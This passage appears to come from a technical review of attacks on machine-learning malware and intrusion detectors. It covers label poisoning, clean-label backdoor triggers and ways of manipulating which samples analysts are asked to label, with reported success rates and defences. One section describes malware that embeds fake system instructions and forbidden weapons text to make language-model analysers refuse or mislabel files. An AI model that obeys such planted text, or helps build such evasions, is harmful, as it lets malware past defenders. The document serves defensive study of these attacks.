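In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran tens of thousands of malware files through programs that automatically disguise malware. They then labelled some of the disguised files benign and added them to the training data of a LightGBM detector. Before poisoning, 26.1% of the disguised files held back for testing got past the detector. After the researchers added mislabelled files equal to 0.5% of the training data, 92.8% got past. The detector's F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996.

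The model had apparently learned to treat traces of the disguising programs as a sign of harmless software. That is close to a backdoor, and an attacker could use it by running future malware through the same programs. The size of the effect is less certain, because the data came from only 17 malware families with many similar files. A detector trained on the unpoisoned version of this data caught 27.5% of the malware in Košťál and Jureček's other, more varied data set. On that second set, 72.9% of disguised files got past the detector before any poisoning, so poisoning could do less additional harm.

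They also varied the share of disguised files with wrong labels. On the first data set, when 10% were wrong, the added files generally helped the defender, because the detector learned to recognise disguised malware from the other 90%. When 20% or more were wrong, the added files did harm at every dose tested. On the second data set, the effect changed from helpful to harmful at around 30%. A labelling step can therefore make some mistakes on an attacker's files, but it has to label most of them correctly. Most of the ten leading antivirus products that Košťál and Jureček tried held up well against the disguised files, so a pipeline that relies on good engines would probably keep the share of wrong labels below the harmful level against these particular tools.

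### Whether a real pipeline would accept these labels

All four teams put the samples into the training set themselves. This amounts to setting $q$, the fraction that survives the pipeline, to 1 in the earlier formula for how many files an attacker must submit.

| Study | Did real engines assign the wrong label? | Did a victim collect the samples? | What the team trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Yes, on VirusTotal, from benign to malicious | Assumed | Rows with changed labels or feature values |
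| Yang, Wang and colleagues | Benign to malicious on VirusTotal; both directions on 13 local engines | Assumed | Doctored files |
| Dolejš and colleagues | No, the team imposed it | Assumed | Doctored files |
| Košťál and Jureček | No, the team imposed it | Assumed | Doctored files |

The assumption is reasonable for some pipelines, since many research groups train on public data sets, such as the original EMBER, that take their labels from VirusTotal. Yang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real pipelines may also check where a file came from, remove duplicates, re-scan files later or send them to a human, but leave testing those steps to future work.

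EMBER2024's published threshold of five detections would not stop either attack, since the doctored apps averaged 13 detections and the doctored Windows files 25.9. Its 30-day wait before the final scan also might not help much. The wait gives engines time to recognise new malware, but they already recognise the planted patterns and are unlikely to withdraw a correct match. This is a guess, because neither team re-scanned its files a month later.

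Removing near-duplicates would reduce the number of copies used in the targeted attacks, but it would do less against AndroVenom's availability attack, where every doctored app comes from a different original. A duplicate check would catch a doctored app only if its original was also in the collection, and the pipeline would then need a rule for choosing between the two labels.

The source of the benign files may matter most. Lan and colleagues describe a common practice in which researchers take benign Android apps from the Google Play store and benign Windows programs from a moderated package collection, and use VirusTotal only for malware. This pipeline takes no benign labels from a public feed, so an attacker using the methods of Dolejš and colleagues or Košťál and Jureček would first have to get malware into the store or the package collection. The pipeline is still vulnerable to false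 malicious labels. EMBER2024 took both benign and malicious files from VirusTotal, so it is exposed to false labels of both kinds, at least in principle.

### Analysts and language models as label sources

Sending doubtful files to an analyst helps only if the analyst labels them more accurately than the engines do. None of the four studies tested this, and the doctored Android apps would be hard to label. An analyst would see about a dozen engines naming the same malware family and would find a genuine piece of that malware inside the app. Whether an app is malicious when it contains malware it never runs is partly a matter of definition. Two careful analysts could disagree, so an operator should write down a rule before such files arrive. For a detector that never looks at the hidden piece, the useful label is benign, because the detector's features describe only the harmless part of the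 app.

Lan and colleagues also note that doctored files would themselves waste analysts' time, which is already scarce.

Language models could take over some of this work. Saul and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 1,000 reports, each describing what a program did in a sandbox, a sealed test machine. Half of the programs were malware. The model correctly classified 96.2% of the malware but also classified 8.8% of the harmless programs as malicious.

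That error rate is worse than it sounds when the model's outputs are used as training labels. If a feed of 100,000 files contains 5,000 pieces of malware, the model would label about 4,800 of them as malicious, but it would also label about 8,400 harmless files as malicious. Nearly two thirds of the malicious labels would be wrong even without an attacker.

Saul and colleagues reduced the errors by having the model write its reasons for flagging programs as rules, which they could test. The model had classified a harmless program as malicious partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. The rule for this behavior matched 158 of 7,006 benign files, so they discarded it. They kept 8,648 of 13,998 rules and had the model classify a file directly only when few rules matched. The false positive rate fell to 0.24%, with recall at 93.6%.

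The test keeps a rule only if it matches no file in the benign collection, so an attacker who got a single piece of malware into that collection, mislabelled as benign, could eliminate every rule that matches it. Operators who adopt this method need a benign collection that outsiders can't add to.

Malware authors already write text aimed at these models. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) calls techniques meant to obstruct automated analysis "AI-analysis evasion". Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls the June 2025 prototype from MITRE's catalogue the first documented case.

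Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes a later approach, in which spyware opens with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so this one appears to be meant for scanners that pass the start of a file to a language model, which might then refuse to continue. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) also describes a code comment that exploits a model's refusal to help with weapons.

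Cloudflare, which runs customers' small programs on its network, found that some scripts for disguising internet traffic contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI in several languages. According to Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception*, the notices targeted the automated system that audits such programs. The problem extends beyond ordinary malware to skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) is part of a series that analysed 35,878 skills.

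These cases show that attackers are trying to influence AI reviewers, but none of the accounts reports a wrong label reaching a training set. If an operator used such a model to label training data, the model could do harm by refusing to label a file as well as by obeying the attacker. The effect of a refusal would depend on how the pipeline handles a file without a label. Treating the file as benign poisons the training set directly. Discarding it is safer, but the next detector then never learns from that malware, which may suit the malware's author just as well.

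A refusal is a good reason to look more closely at the file. In the test by Saul and colleagues, the model failed to answer on three files because of content restrictions, and all three were malware. An operator can also have the model judge a script with and without its comments. Comments don't affect what the program does, so a verdict that changes when they are removed is suspicious.

Using sandbox reports instead of code reduces an attacker's control over the data but does not eliminate it. The reports list file names, processes and registry entries, and the malware's author can choose many of those names.

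### Warning signs in the labels

Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend checking a file further if its detection count is close to the threshold, the engines disagree about it, or its label changes abruptly. They did not test how well these signs work, but the published numbers give some indication.

Checking for detection counts near the threshold is more likely to reveal a crude attack than either of these two. With a threshold of five, neither 13 nor 25.9 detections is close. Disagreement between engines is more informative, since 13 detections out of 62 means that about four in five engines did not flag the file. But new malware often gets similarly low agreement in its first days, so low agreement justifies a second look rather than automatic rejection. This check also requires each engine's verdict, so it can't be used in a pipeline that stores only the final label.

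Sudden label changes are common even without an attack, but Zhu and colleagues found that many soon reverse, so waiting a few days removes much of the noise. Any alteration to a file gives it a new hash, so a doctored file has no label history, and the operator can see the change only by comparing the file with closely related ones. For example, if no engine has flagged a program for two years and a nearly identical new file has 20 detections, the two are worth examining together. Lan and colleagues suggest searching for files that have almost the same features but opposite labels.

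The digital signature can help tell the two apps in such a pair apart. Altering an Android app invalidates its original signature, so Lan and colleagues propose that vendors keep lists of legitimate apps by signature. If the newer app lacks the original's signature, it may still be harmful, but its label shouldn't count against the original.

The most direct check is to run the file in a sandbox and compare its behaviour with its label. A doctored app from the AndroVenom experiment behaves just like the harmless original, which contradicts its malicious label. Malware falsely labelled benign should be detectable by its behaviour, provided it runs in the sandbox.

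A malicious label is much more suspect when the program ran normally and did nothing suspicious than when its sandbox report is empty or very short. Saul and colleagues found that most of the malware their rules missed had produced sparse reports, either because it crashed or, probably, because it detected the sandbox and did little. Poisoned samples may not run either, because they only need to be in the training data.

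Sandboxing every file is rarely practical. A run can take five minutes or more, and at five minutes each, the estimated 560,000 new malware samples a day would occupy nearly 2,000 test machines continuously. Most operators will have to reserve the sandbox for files that quicker checks have already flagged as doubtful.

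## Backdoors planted with correctly labelled samples

An attacker can plant a backdoor using only harmless programs. They add an unusual combination of feature values to the files and submit them wherever the operator collects samples. Engines, sandboxes and analysts correctly label the files benign, so a sandbox run, which can expose a false label, does not reveal the attack. If enough of these files reach the training set, the next model learns to treat the combination as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then adds it to their malware, and the detector lets the malware through.

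The labels are correct, but the model draws the wrong conclusion about the pattern because the attacker chooses which files contain it. A drift detector also learns from past samples, so it is vulnerable to the same attack.

### Why a rare pattern gains weight quickly

Suppose a training set holds 50,000 benign and 50,000 malicious files. A common pattern of feature values appears in 20,000 files of each kind, and a rare one appears in five of each. Neither pattern yet helps to tell malware from benign software. The attacker then adds 100 benign files with one pattern or the other.

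| Pattern | Benign files with it | Malicious files with it | Benign to malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, before the attack | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Common, after 100 added files | 20,100 | 20,000 | 1.005 to 1 |
| Rare, before the attack | 5 | 5 | 1 to 1 |
| Rare, after 100 added files | 105 | 5 | 21 to 1 |

Bringing the common pattern to 21 to 1 would take 400,000 added files, four times the original training set.

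A piece of malware might have other features that make it ten times as likely to be malicious as benign. A simple detector might multiply this ratio by the one for the pattern. If the malware carries the common pattern, the result is still almost ten to one malicious. If it carries the rare pattern, the result is about two to one benign, and the detector lets the malware through.

Most detectors learn by adjusting to reduce their errors, not by counting alone, and a pattern that appears only in files the model already gets right does little to reduce those errors. The backdoor in the earlier made-up example worked because the added files scored 8, above the threshold of 5, so the model could classify them correctly only by using the header value. If they had scored 2, the model would already have classified them correctly, and training would not have taught it to use the header. The most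 effective poison is therefore a harmless file that already looks malicious. Researchers took some years to exploit this fully.

### Explanation scores as a guide

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, were among the first to plant such a backdoor in a malware detector. To find out which features would sway the model, they used SHAP, a method for explaining individual predictions. SHAP splits the score that a model gives a file $x$ into a starting value $\phi_0$ and a contribution $\phi_j$ from each of the $M$ features:

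$$\text{score}(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi_j$$

A positive contribution pushes the file towards a malicious verdict and a negative one towards a benign verdict. Adding up one feature's contributions over many files shows how strongly, and in which direction, it influences the model's verdicts.

The triggers were chosen in two ways. The independent method takes the most influential features and gives each one a value that is rare or that barely changes the score. After three or four features, no ordinary file shares the combination. The combined method starts with a value that is common in harmless files and pushes the score strongly towards benign. It then picks each further value only from files that contain all the values chosen so far. Hundreds or thousands of ordinary harmless files can share the resulting combination, which makes the poisoned files harder to pick out. However,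 those ordinary files also affect what the model learns about the combination, so the poisoned files have less influence.

The main tests used the original EMBER data, with 600,000 labelled training files, half of them malicious, and 2,351 features. When the attacker could change any feature, a version of the independent method had these attack success rates against LightGBM:

| Features in the trigger | 0.25% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 2% poisoned |
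|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 44% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 69% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| 16 | 98% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average. The combined method was weaker with small triggers, reaching 76% with an eight-feature trigger and 1% of the training data poisoned.

A neural network trained on the same features needed larger triggers. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, the combined method reached 95% success with a 32-feature trigger. More poison did not reliably strengthen the attack and sometimes weakened it. With a 16-feature trigger from the independent method, success fell from 79% at 0.5% poisoned to 46% at 2%. Severi, Meyer and colleagues don't explain the drop.

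Limiting what the attacker knew made a modest difference. An attacker with only 20% of the training data did about 4% worse. An attacker who designed the trigger using a neural network and then used it against LightGBM still cut the detection of triggered malware by about 82%, with 1% of the training data poisoned.

The attack lost far more of its effect when the files had to keep working. Most EMBER features come from hashing, which maps many strings and names to a fixed set of counters, and an attacker can't easily set those counters to chosen values. That left 35 features the attacker could change, only 17 of them independently of the others. At a 1% poisoning rate, the independent method's success against LightGBM fell from nearly 100% to 44%, and the combined method's fell from nearly 100% to 17%. The paper describes the attack as only "slightly decreased", which understates the drop,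 but adds that doubling the poison to 2% restored much of the effect.

In other runs with the 17 features, the attack succeeded between 43% and 55% of the time, including some where the attacker had no direct access to the model. The most restricted attacker had a different kind of model from the target, a fifth of the data and the less conspicuous combined trigger. This attacker lowered detection by about 11% after poisoning 1% of the training data and 40% after poisoning 4%.

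Severi, Meyer and colleagues also modified real programs. They successfully added the trigger meant for LightGBM to 75 of 100 harmless files, and a sandbox still classified all 75 as benign. Two antivirus products also gave the same results for every harmless file as before, which supports the claim that the labels would stay correct. Malware was harder to modify, and only 47 of 100 malicious files could carry the same trigger and still behave maliciously in the sandbox. This matters less to an attacker who writes their own malware and can design it around the trigger.

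The method also worked on other formats. On a set of 10,000 PDF files, the attack succeeded 79% of the time with 1.5% poisoned, though results at lower poisoning rates varied widely between runs. On Android, where the attacker could only add features, it succeeded 57% of the time with 2% poisoned.

These experiments, like those with doctored labels, don't show whether a backdoor needs a fixed share of the training set or a fixed number of files. The counting example suggests a fixed number, but a real model may fail to separate a very small group of files from the rest. The LightGBM detector here had 100 trees with up to 31 leaves each, so it could split the data at most 3,000 times, and it might never use a split to isolate 100 poisoned files among ten million.

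### Protecting one file or one family

Most attackers don't need a backdoor that works for any malware. In *Being Single Has Benefits*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) tried to hide a single malicious file. They took the harmless files most similar to it, added a small pattern of structural features to those files and to the malicious file, and retrained the detector. They repeated this for 100 files from each of 234 malware families.

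| Detector | Poison needed to halve detection | Poison needed to hide the file completely | Accuracy on ordinary files afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 4.1% | 8.7% | 97.1% |
| Neural network | 3.7% | 7.5% | 94.9% |

Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both cases. In a comparison attack on whole families, poisoning 1% of the data cut LightGBM's detection of the chosen family from 95% to 47%. But it also lowered overall accuracy from 98% to 95%, a drop that a vendor would probably notice.

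Hiding one file requires very high poisoning rates, and Shapira and colleagues estimate that a real attacker would need a few million files. They suggest that the attacker could instead get the pattern into a popular code library, so that other people's software would spread it. That would avoid a flood of submissions from one source, but the attacker could not choose which harmless files carried the pattern, and the attack was weaker with randomly chosen files. The evidence that the attack affects only one file is also weak, because the rest of the malware in the tests did not carry the pattern. The detector might also have missed that malware if the pattern had been added.

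Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, made that test central to their design. They reasoned that malware authors have little interest in protecting anyone else's work, and looked for a trigger that works only in combination with traits the author's own malware already shares. If $T$ is the author's malware, $R$ all other malware, $B$ the benign files and $m$ the trigger, the search minimises

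$$\lambda_1\, l(T+m,\ \text{benign}) + \lambda_2\, l(R+m,\ \text{malicious}) + \lambda_3\, l(B+m,\ \text{benign}) + \lambda_4 \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Each $l$ is the penalty when the poisoned model gives those files, with the trigger added, a verdict other than the one listed. The last term keeps the trigger small, and the $\lambda$ weights set how much each term counts. Yang, Chen and colleagues gave the first term five times the weight of the next two, since a malware author cares more about getting their own malware through than about keeping others' out. The best trigger and the poisoned model depend on each other, so the program improves them in turn.

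The attack was tested on a neural network, using a dataset of 149,534 Android apps that combined malware from 400 families with a large benign set. The poisoning rate was only 0.1%, or about 100 apps. Across ten target families, the trigger let between 74% and 98% of the malware author's own samples evade detection, along with between 9% and 66% of everyone else's malware. The poisoned models had F1 scores between 0.923 and 0.928 on ordinary apps, compared with 0.926 for a clean model.

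For three of the families, they also built the trigger from code taken from harmless apps, so that the modified apps would keep working:

| Target family | Own malware passed, any features | Other malware passed, any features | Own malware passed, working apps | Other malware passed, working apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 98% | 23% | 93% | 13% |
| Leadbolt | 93% | 9% | 79% | 4% |
| Tencentprotect | 95% | 50% | 92% | 42% |

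This requirement weakened the Android attack much less than the one on EMBER, probably because the Android attacker could use 2,171 of 10,000 features, while the EMBER attacker could use only 17 of 2,351. A constraint that protects a Windows detector may therefore do little to protect an Android one. Malware families that resemble others, such as Tencentprotect, were harder to shield from detection selectively.

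The attack also worked fairly well when the attacker knew less. With 20% of the training data, the success rate was between 78% and 93% across the three target families. With 10%, it fell to 49% for Tencentprotect but stayed at 75% or more for the other two. When the defender already had two thirds of the target family's samples, correctly labelled, at least 88% of the remaining malware still evaded detection. However, the tests mixed old and new apps at random, so they don't show whether a trigger would still work on malware written a year later.

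A selective backdoor is harder to detect because the model still labels most malware that happens to carry the trigger as malicious. One inspection method trains thousands of clean and backdoored models, then trains another model to tell them apart by their outputs. It had an area under the curve of 0.96 (0.5 is chance) for a backdoor that protected all malware, but only 0.52 to 0.55 for the selective backdoors. The comparison is a little unfair, because the search was narrowed to roughly the features the first backdoor used but covered all 10,000 features for the selective ones. Even with the search narrowed to the 2,171 usable features, though, the method did no better than chance against the working-app version.

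### Networks that read raw bytes

Detectors that feed a file's bytes directly into a neural network, without hand-chosen features, proved much harder to backdoor this way. D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues, in *Lookin' Out My Backdoor!*, trained two such networks, MalConv and AvastNet, on 500,000 files and then updated them with about 64,000 newer ones. Some of the harmless files in the update contained a fixed string of random bytes as the trigger.

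The attack essentially failed on MalConv. Even with 30% of the update poisoned, at most 8.5% of the triggered malware got through, and a cleanly updated MalConv already missed about 4% of malware. AvastNet was more vulnerable. Up to 39.4% of the triggered malware got past it, with 5% of the update poisoned, but the success rate rose and fell without a clear trend as the poison increased. When the attacker could also mislabel malware as benign, the same kind of trigger succeeded 79% to 91% of the time with 30% of the update poisoned. Both networks could therefore learn the trigger string, but they learned it much less reliably from correctly labelled files.

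D'Onghia and colleagues suspect that the pooling layers, which keep only the strongest signals from each part of the network, discard the faint signal that the trigger produces. They therefore designed a trigger from the network's internal features, choosing values strong enough to survive pooling. Many different byte strings can produce those values, so the poisoned files need not share any visible string.

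This second attack worked perfectly against MalConv at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but only when the attacker had a copy of the network. An attacker who knew the design and had a fifth of the original training data reached a 38% success rate with 3% poisoning. Without that data, the best success rate was 32%, with 9% poisoning. The attacker's knowledge mattered far more here than on EMBER, so keeping a raw-byte model secret offers some protection.

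Simple triggers are therefore a weak threat to these networks when the labels are correct. This is good evidence that not every rare pattern works as a trigger, and success rates measured on LightGBM may not apply to other detectors.

### Choosing which harmless files to poison

The networks' resistance depended on which harmless files carried the trigger. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) kept a simple fixed trigger and changed the files that carried it. Before adding the trigger, a search program altered parts of each harmless file that do not affect how it runs, until the current detector gave the file a high malicious score. The file was still harmless, so its correct label was still benign. When the operator fine-tuned the detector on these files, the network had a large error to correct, and it could do so consistently by treating the trigger as a sign that a file was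 benign.

With 1% of the training files poisoned (320 files), the trigger alone succeeded about 5% of the time against MalConv. With the altered files, it succeeded 65% to 73% of the time, depending on the alteration method. Random alterations without the search brought no clear improvement, so the gain came from the files' malicious-looking scores rather than the extra content.

These figures are averages over five runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 points, and are well below the "over 90%" in the paper's summary. On a newer network, MalConvGCG, the same change raised success only from 10% to 14% at 1% poisoned, which is within the variation between runs. At 10% poisoned, success rose from 27% to between 38% and 46%. A more carefully designed trigger from earlier work succeeded against MalConvGCG 65% of the time at 1% poisoned without the altered files, and over 99% of the time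 with them.

Xin and colleagues also checked the labels by submitting 100 poisoned files of each type to VirusTotal, with a note explaining what they were. On average, about 0.5 engines flagged each file, and 1% of the files reached five detections. EMBER2024's rule would discard any file with one to four detections, but an average of 0.5 means that at least half of the files had none and would have entered training as benign. When the search started from pieces of real malware instead of random content, 97% of the files reached five detections and the backdoor failed. Sending files to many independent engines therefore gives an operator some protection, but only against the version built from real malware.

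For each file, the search tries 20 candidates in each of 50 rounds, so 320 files need about 320,000 queries to a detector that returns a score. A vendor could make this harder by returning only a verdict or limiting the number of queries. Xin and colleagues checked only that the altered programs were still valid files, and did not run them.

Finding suitable files can be easier than making them. D'Onghia and colleagues suggest using harmless programs that the current detector wrongly flags, because a vendor is more likely to collect those for its next update. This makes false-positive appeals an especially useful channel for the attack, since every justified appeal involves such a file.

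### Strong triggers are easier to spot

*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, October 2026) separated the choice of files from that of trigger values. The researchers used LightGBM with parts of the 2018 version of EMBER and of EMBER2024, and limited the trigger to 17 or 19 features that an attacker could plausibly change. They poisoned 1% of the training set and compared eight ways of choosing the values. They counted an attack as successful only if the clean model caught the malware with the trigger in place, which rules out triggers that merely help malware evade any detector.

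The choice of files had the larger effect on the newer data. With randomly chosen harmless files, none of the eight methods succeeded more than 18% of the time on EMBER2024. With harmless files that resembled malware, every method exceeded 67%, and three reached about 99%. On the 2018 data, methods using random files succeeded up to 78% of the time, well above the 44% that Severi, Meyer and colleagues found with a similar set-up. The newer study trained on far fewer files, and its results varied by as much as 15 points between runs, so neither number is a reliable estimate for another detector.

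The values determined how easily a defender could find the poison. Utomo and colleagues used an isolation forest, a program that looks for rows unlike the rest. With malware-like files, six of the methods gave these results:

| How the attacker chose the trigger values | Success, 2018 data | Poison found, 2018 data | Success, EMBER2024 | Poison found, EMBER2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
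| Frequent values with little effect on the score | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Values near the top of the usual range | 94% | 6% | 93% | 29% |
| Low-effect values that occur together | 79% | 1% | 99% | 10% |
| Severi's combined method | 87% | 0% | 72% | 3% |
| Values from typical benign files | 43% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

As the counting example suggests, the rarest values make a strong backdoor but stand out in the training data, because almost nothing else shares the pattern. Values from typical benign files are nearly invisible but make a much weaker backdoor. Hiding the poison does not always weaken the backdoor much, however. On EMBER2024, the two methods in the middle of the table hid most of the poison and lost little success. Two other filters ranked the methods in roughly the same way.

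To judge a reported success rate, an operator therefore needs to know how much of the poison a filter would have removed before training. The success rates in the table were measured before filtering, so the table doesn't fully show how well a backdoor would work afterwards. If a filter removes 29% of the poison, the backdoor might work almost as well as before or much less well, depending on how steeply success rises with the amount of poison. Utomo and colleagues also changed only feature values, without building actual programs, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a working attack would achieve.

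### Triggers made of network traffic

Intrusion detectors face the same attack, but the attacker works with connections instead of files. Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, attacked detectors that read connection logs from Zeek, a widely used monitoring tool. The detector summarises each machine's connections in a 30-second window using features such as counts, totals, minimums and maximums. An attacker can add connections to a window but can't remove any, so the trigger is a short series of extra connections that pushes a few of these features to chosen values.

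The main test used traffic from a university network that included a botnet, a group of infected computers under one attacker's control. The trigger affected eight features. Poisoning 0.1% of the training windows let up to 70% of triggered botnet traffic past a boosted-tree detector, and poisoning 1% let 95% through with the best method. A neural network was again more resistant.

The attacker could choose the features without querying the detector. On average, a decision tree trained on the attacker's own traffic identified useful features at least as well as SHAP scores from the victim's detector. Avoiding queries means the attack takes less effort and the defender has one less chance to notice it. However, the attacker's traffic came from the same capture as the test data, so it resembled the victim's traffic more closely than an outsider's probably would.

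The attack was also less stealthy than those on malware detectors. The F1 score on ordinary traffic changed by an average of just under 0.037 across the experiments. The clean boosted-tree detector scored 0.959, so a loss of that size would nearly double its distance from a perfect score, though Severi, Boboila and colleagues call the side effects minimal.

Whether the labels are correct is also debatable. In the basic version of the attack, the attacker adds connections by replaying recorded botnet traffic on a machine whose traffic the operator regards as benign. If the operator labels traffic by machine, the window containing these connections keeps its benign label. An analyst who examined the connections might label the window malicious, and the detector would then learn to flag the trigger.

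## Manipulating which samples the analyst is asked to label

In the backdoor experiments on malware detectors, researchers put the poisoned files straight into the training set. When analysts supply the labels, a file enters the training set only if a selection rule picks it from the files collected that month. This makes poisoning harder, but an attacker who can predict the rule can use a few files to influence the detector far out of proportion to their number.

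Operators need such a rule because neither manual analysis nor sandboxing scales, as *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) notes. But even a few expert labels improve detection. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) retrained a detector weekly on VirusTotal submissions, which totaled 1.1 million files over two and a half years. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the detector caught 72% of malware without reviewers, 77% with ten reviews a day and 89% with 80.

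They simulated the reviewers, using scan results from at least eight months later as the correct labels. When the simulated reviewers missed 10% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless files, the 89% fell to 82%. Eighty reviews a day covered only about 7% of the incoming files, so the choice of files mattered. The team's selection method beat plain uncertainty sampling by 17 percentage points.

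### How uncertainty sampling chooses

Uncertainty sampling picks the files that the current model finds hardest to classify. If $p(x)$ is the model's estimate of the probability that file $x$ is malicious, a common measure of its uncertainty is the entropy:

$$H(x) = -p(x)\log_2 p(x) - \bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)\log_2\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)$$

Entropy is 1 when $p(x)$ is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the model becomes certain either way. A file with a probability of 0.55 has an entropy of 0.99, one at 0.08 has 0.40, and one at 0.97 has 0.19. With a budget of 200 labels, the analyst gets the 200 files with the highest entropy.

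Two other common rules are least confidence, which picks the files whose most likely class has the lowest probability, and margin sampling, which picks those with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. For a detector that only separates malicious from benign, all three rules rank files identically, because each depends only on how far $p(x)$ is from 0.5.

The rule selects files using only the model's own score, so anyone who can see or estimate that score can predict which files the analyst will get. An attacker can take a harmless file that carries a trigger and adjust it until it scores close to 0.5. The analyst then correctly labels it benign, which puts the backdoor into the training set. An attacker who only wants to slow the defender down can submit borderline files that don't improve the model, so that the analyst labels those instead of new malware.

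Under uncertainty sampling, malware that the model confidently classifies as benign never reaches the analyst. A working backdoor gives malware with the trigger a low score, so this method is a poor way to discover a backdoor that is already in place.

### What crafted files are worth in a small budget

Suppose a detector receives 100,000 files in a month, 500 of them (0.5%) from an attacker, and the analysts can label 200. If 100 of the attacker's files rank high enough to be selected, half of the files the model learns from that month come from the attacker, 100 times the attacker's share of the files received.

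The operator can limit this by drawing some of the files at random. If half of the 200 are random draws, those 100 files contain about 0.5 crafted files on average, and in six months out of ten they contain none. In general, let $B$ be the budget, $r$ the fraction of it that the operator fills at random, $a$ the share of the ranked places that crafted files take, and $c$ the number of crafted files in a pool of $N$. The expected number of crafted files among the new labels is

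$$E = B\left[(1-r)\,a + r\,\frac{c}{N}\right]$$

| How the operator fills 200 places | If crafted files take half the ranked places | If crafted files take all the ranked places |
|---|---|---|
| 200 by rank | 100 | 200 |
| 100 by rank, 100 at random | 50.5 | 100.5 |
| 200 at random | 1 | 1 |

Random draws limit the attacker's share of the samples but don't eliminate it. To take over the random half as well, the attacker would have to submit roughly as many files as everyone else combined. The drawback for the operator is that the model already classifies most randomly drawn files correctly.

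How much damage 100 crafted files do depends on how the operator uses the new labels. If the operator adds the newly labeled files to 100,000 older ones and trains from scratch, the crafted files make up 0.1% of the training set, which is about the poisoning rate at which the selective Android backdoor succeeded. If the operator instead fine-tunes the existing model on only the new labels, the crafted files make up half of the data.

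Wasting the analysts' time is even simpler. If all 500 crafted files rank above all the others and stay in the pool until they are labeled, the analysts will label nothing else for two and a half months.

### Early attacks and the mixed selection rule

Researchers studied this weakness on simple models first. *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2012) proposed one attack that adds samples to the pool and another that deletes them. Both lowered the sampling efficiency of a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model used in early spam filters. An outsider can add files to a public feed but can rarely delete any, so operators of malware pipelines mainly need to worry about additions.

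Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014), in *Adversarial Active Learning*, argued that security needs active learning more than other fields do, because attackers keep changing what they send, but that active learning also adds new weaknesses and makes some existing ones worse. In their demonstration, they planted samples close to the model's decision boundary, where uncertainty sampling selects samples for the analyst to label.

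Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that this attacker knew too much, namely the true distribution of the data, which nobody knows in practice, and the exact model after every new label. The attack also seemed to depend on the analyst mislabelling the planted samples.

Miller, Hu and colleagues then built a version of the attack that works even when the labels are correct. The attacker still knows the current model and the data pool, and adds one sample before each new label. To create that sample, the attacker moves every known sample onto the decision boundary, where the model is most uncertain, and submits the one whose label would help the model least.

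They compared four ways of choosing samples:

- Uncertainty sampling takes the sample nearest the boundary.
- Random sampling gives every sample the same chance.
- Maximum expected utility estimates how much each possible label would improve the model, and takes the sample with the largest expected improvement.
- A mixed rule uses expected utility with probability $p$ and uncertainty sampling otherwise.

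On artificial data with two features, the attack made uncertainty sampling less accurate for the first 15 labels, after which the model recovered. The harm lasted longer when the model had to tell handwritten fives from sixes using 784 pixel values. In that test, uncertainty sampling picked the attacker's sample every time and went from being the best sampling rule to the worst under attack.

The mixed rule performed well on both data sets. Under attack, accuracy improved as $p$ rose from 0.25 to 0.75, and without an attack the value of $p$ made little difference. With expected utility alone, the model learned quickly at first but ended up less accurate, partly because the rule selected too many samples from one class. Random sampling also withstood the attack, but it was less accurate than the mixed rule on the artificial data and did poorly on the digits when there was no attack.

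These results support mixing in general, but they are weak evidence for any particular mix. The attacker picked the samples with the lowest expected utility, which the utility rule is designed to avoid, and did not adapt to the defence. Expected utility is also impractical for large pools because it needs a trial update of the model for every possible label of every candidate. This is manageable for the experiment's 190 samples, but a pool of 100,000 files would need 200,000 updates. A malware team would more likely mix in random draws. The arithmetic above shows that random draws limit the attacker, but the digit experiment can't show how much accuracy a malware detector would lose by using them.

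### Backdoors designed for selection

Later attacks combined selection with a backdoor. Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021), in *Double-Cross Attacks*, trained a program to generate a noise pattern for images. The pattern had to be too faint for people to notice, but also bring the classifier's two highest class probabilities close together so that margin sampling would pick the image. They added the pattern to pictures that belonged to the target class, so the labels would be correct.

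The attacker did not need a copy of the classifier, but training the generator took up to about 520,000 queries. In one version the attacker saw the classifier's probabilities, and in a harder version only its verdicts. On ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, the retrained classifier gave the verdict the attacker wanted on over 90% of images with the pattern, and its accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. The attack images made up less than 0.1% of the training data. The attacker used a stronger pattern at test time than in the training images to reach these rates. When the attacker saw only verdicts, average success was 68% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 48% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

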